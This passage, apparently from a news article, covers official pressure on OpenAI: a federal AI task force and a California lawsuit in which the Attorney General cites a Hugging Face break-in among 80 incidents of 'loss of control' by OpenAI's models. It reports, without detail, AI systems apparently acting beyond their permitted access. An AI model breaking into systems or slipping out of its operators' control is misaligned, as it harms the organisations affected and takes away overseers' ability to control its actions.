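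Stronger demands may come from government. A federal task force that Trump announced on October 4 is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by around the start of February 2027. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case is about what OpenAI's models did, not about stolen weights, but a court can order a company to produce internal records that a voluntary assessor can only request.
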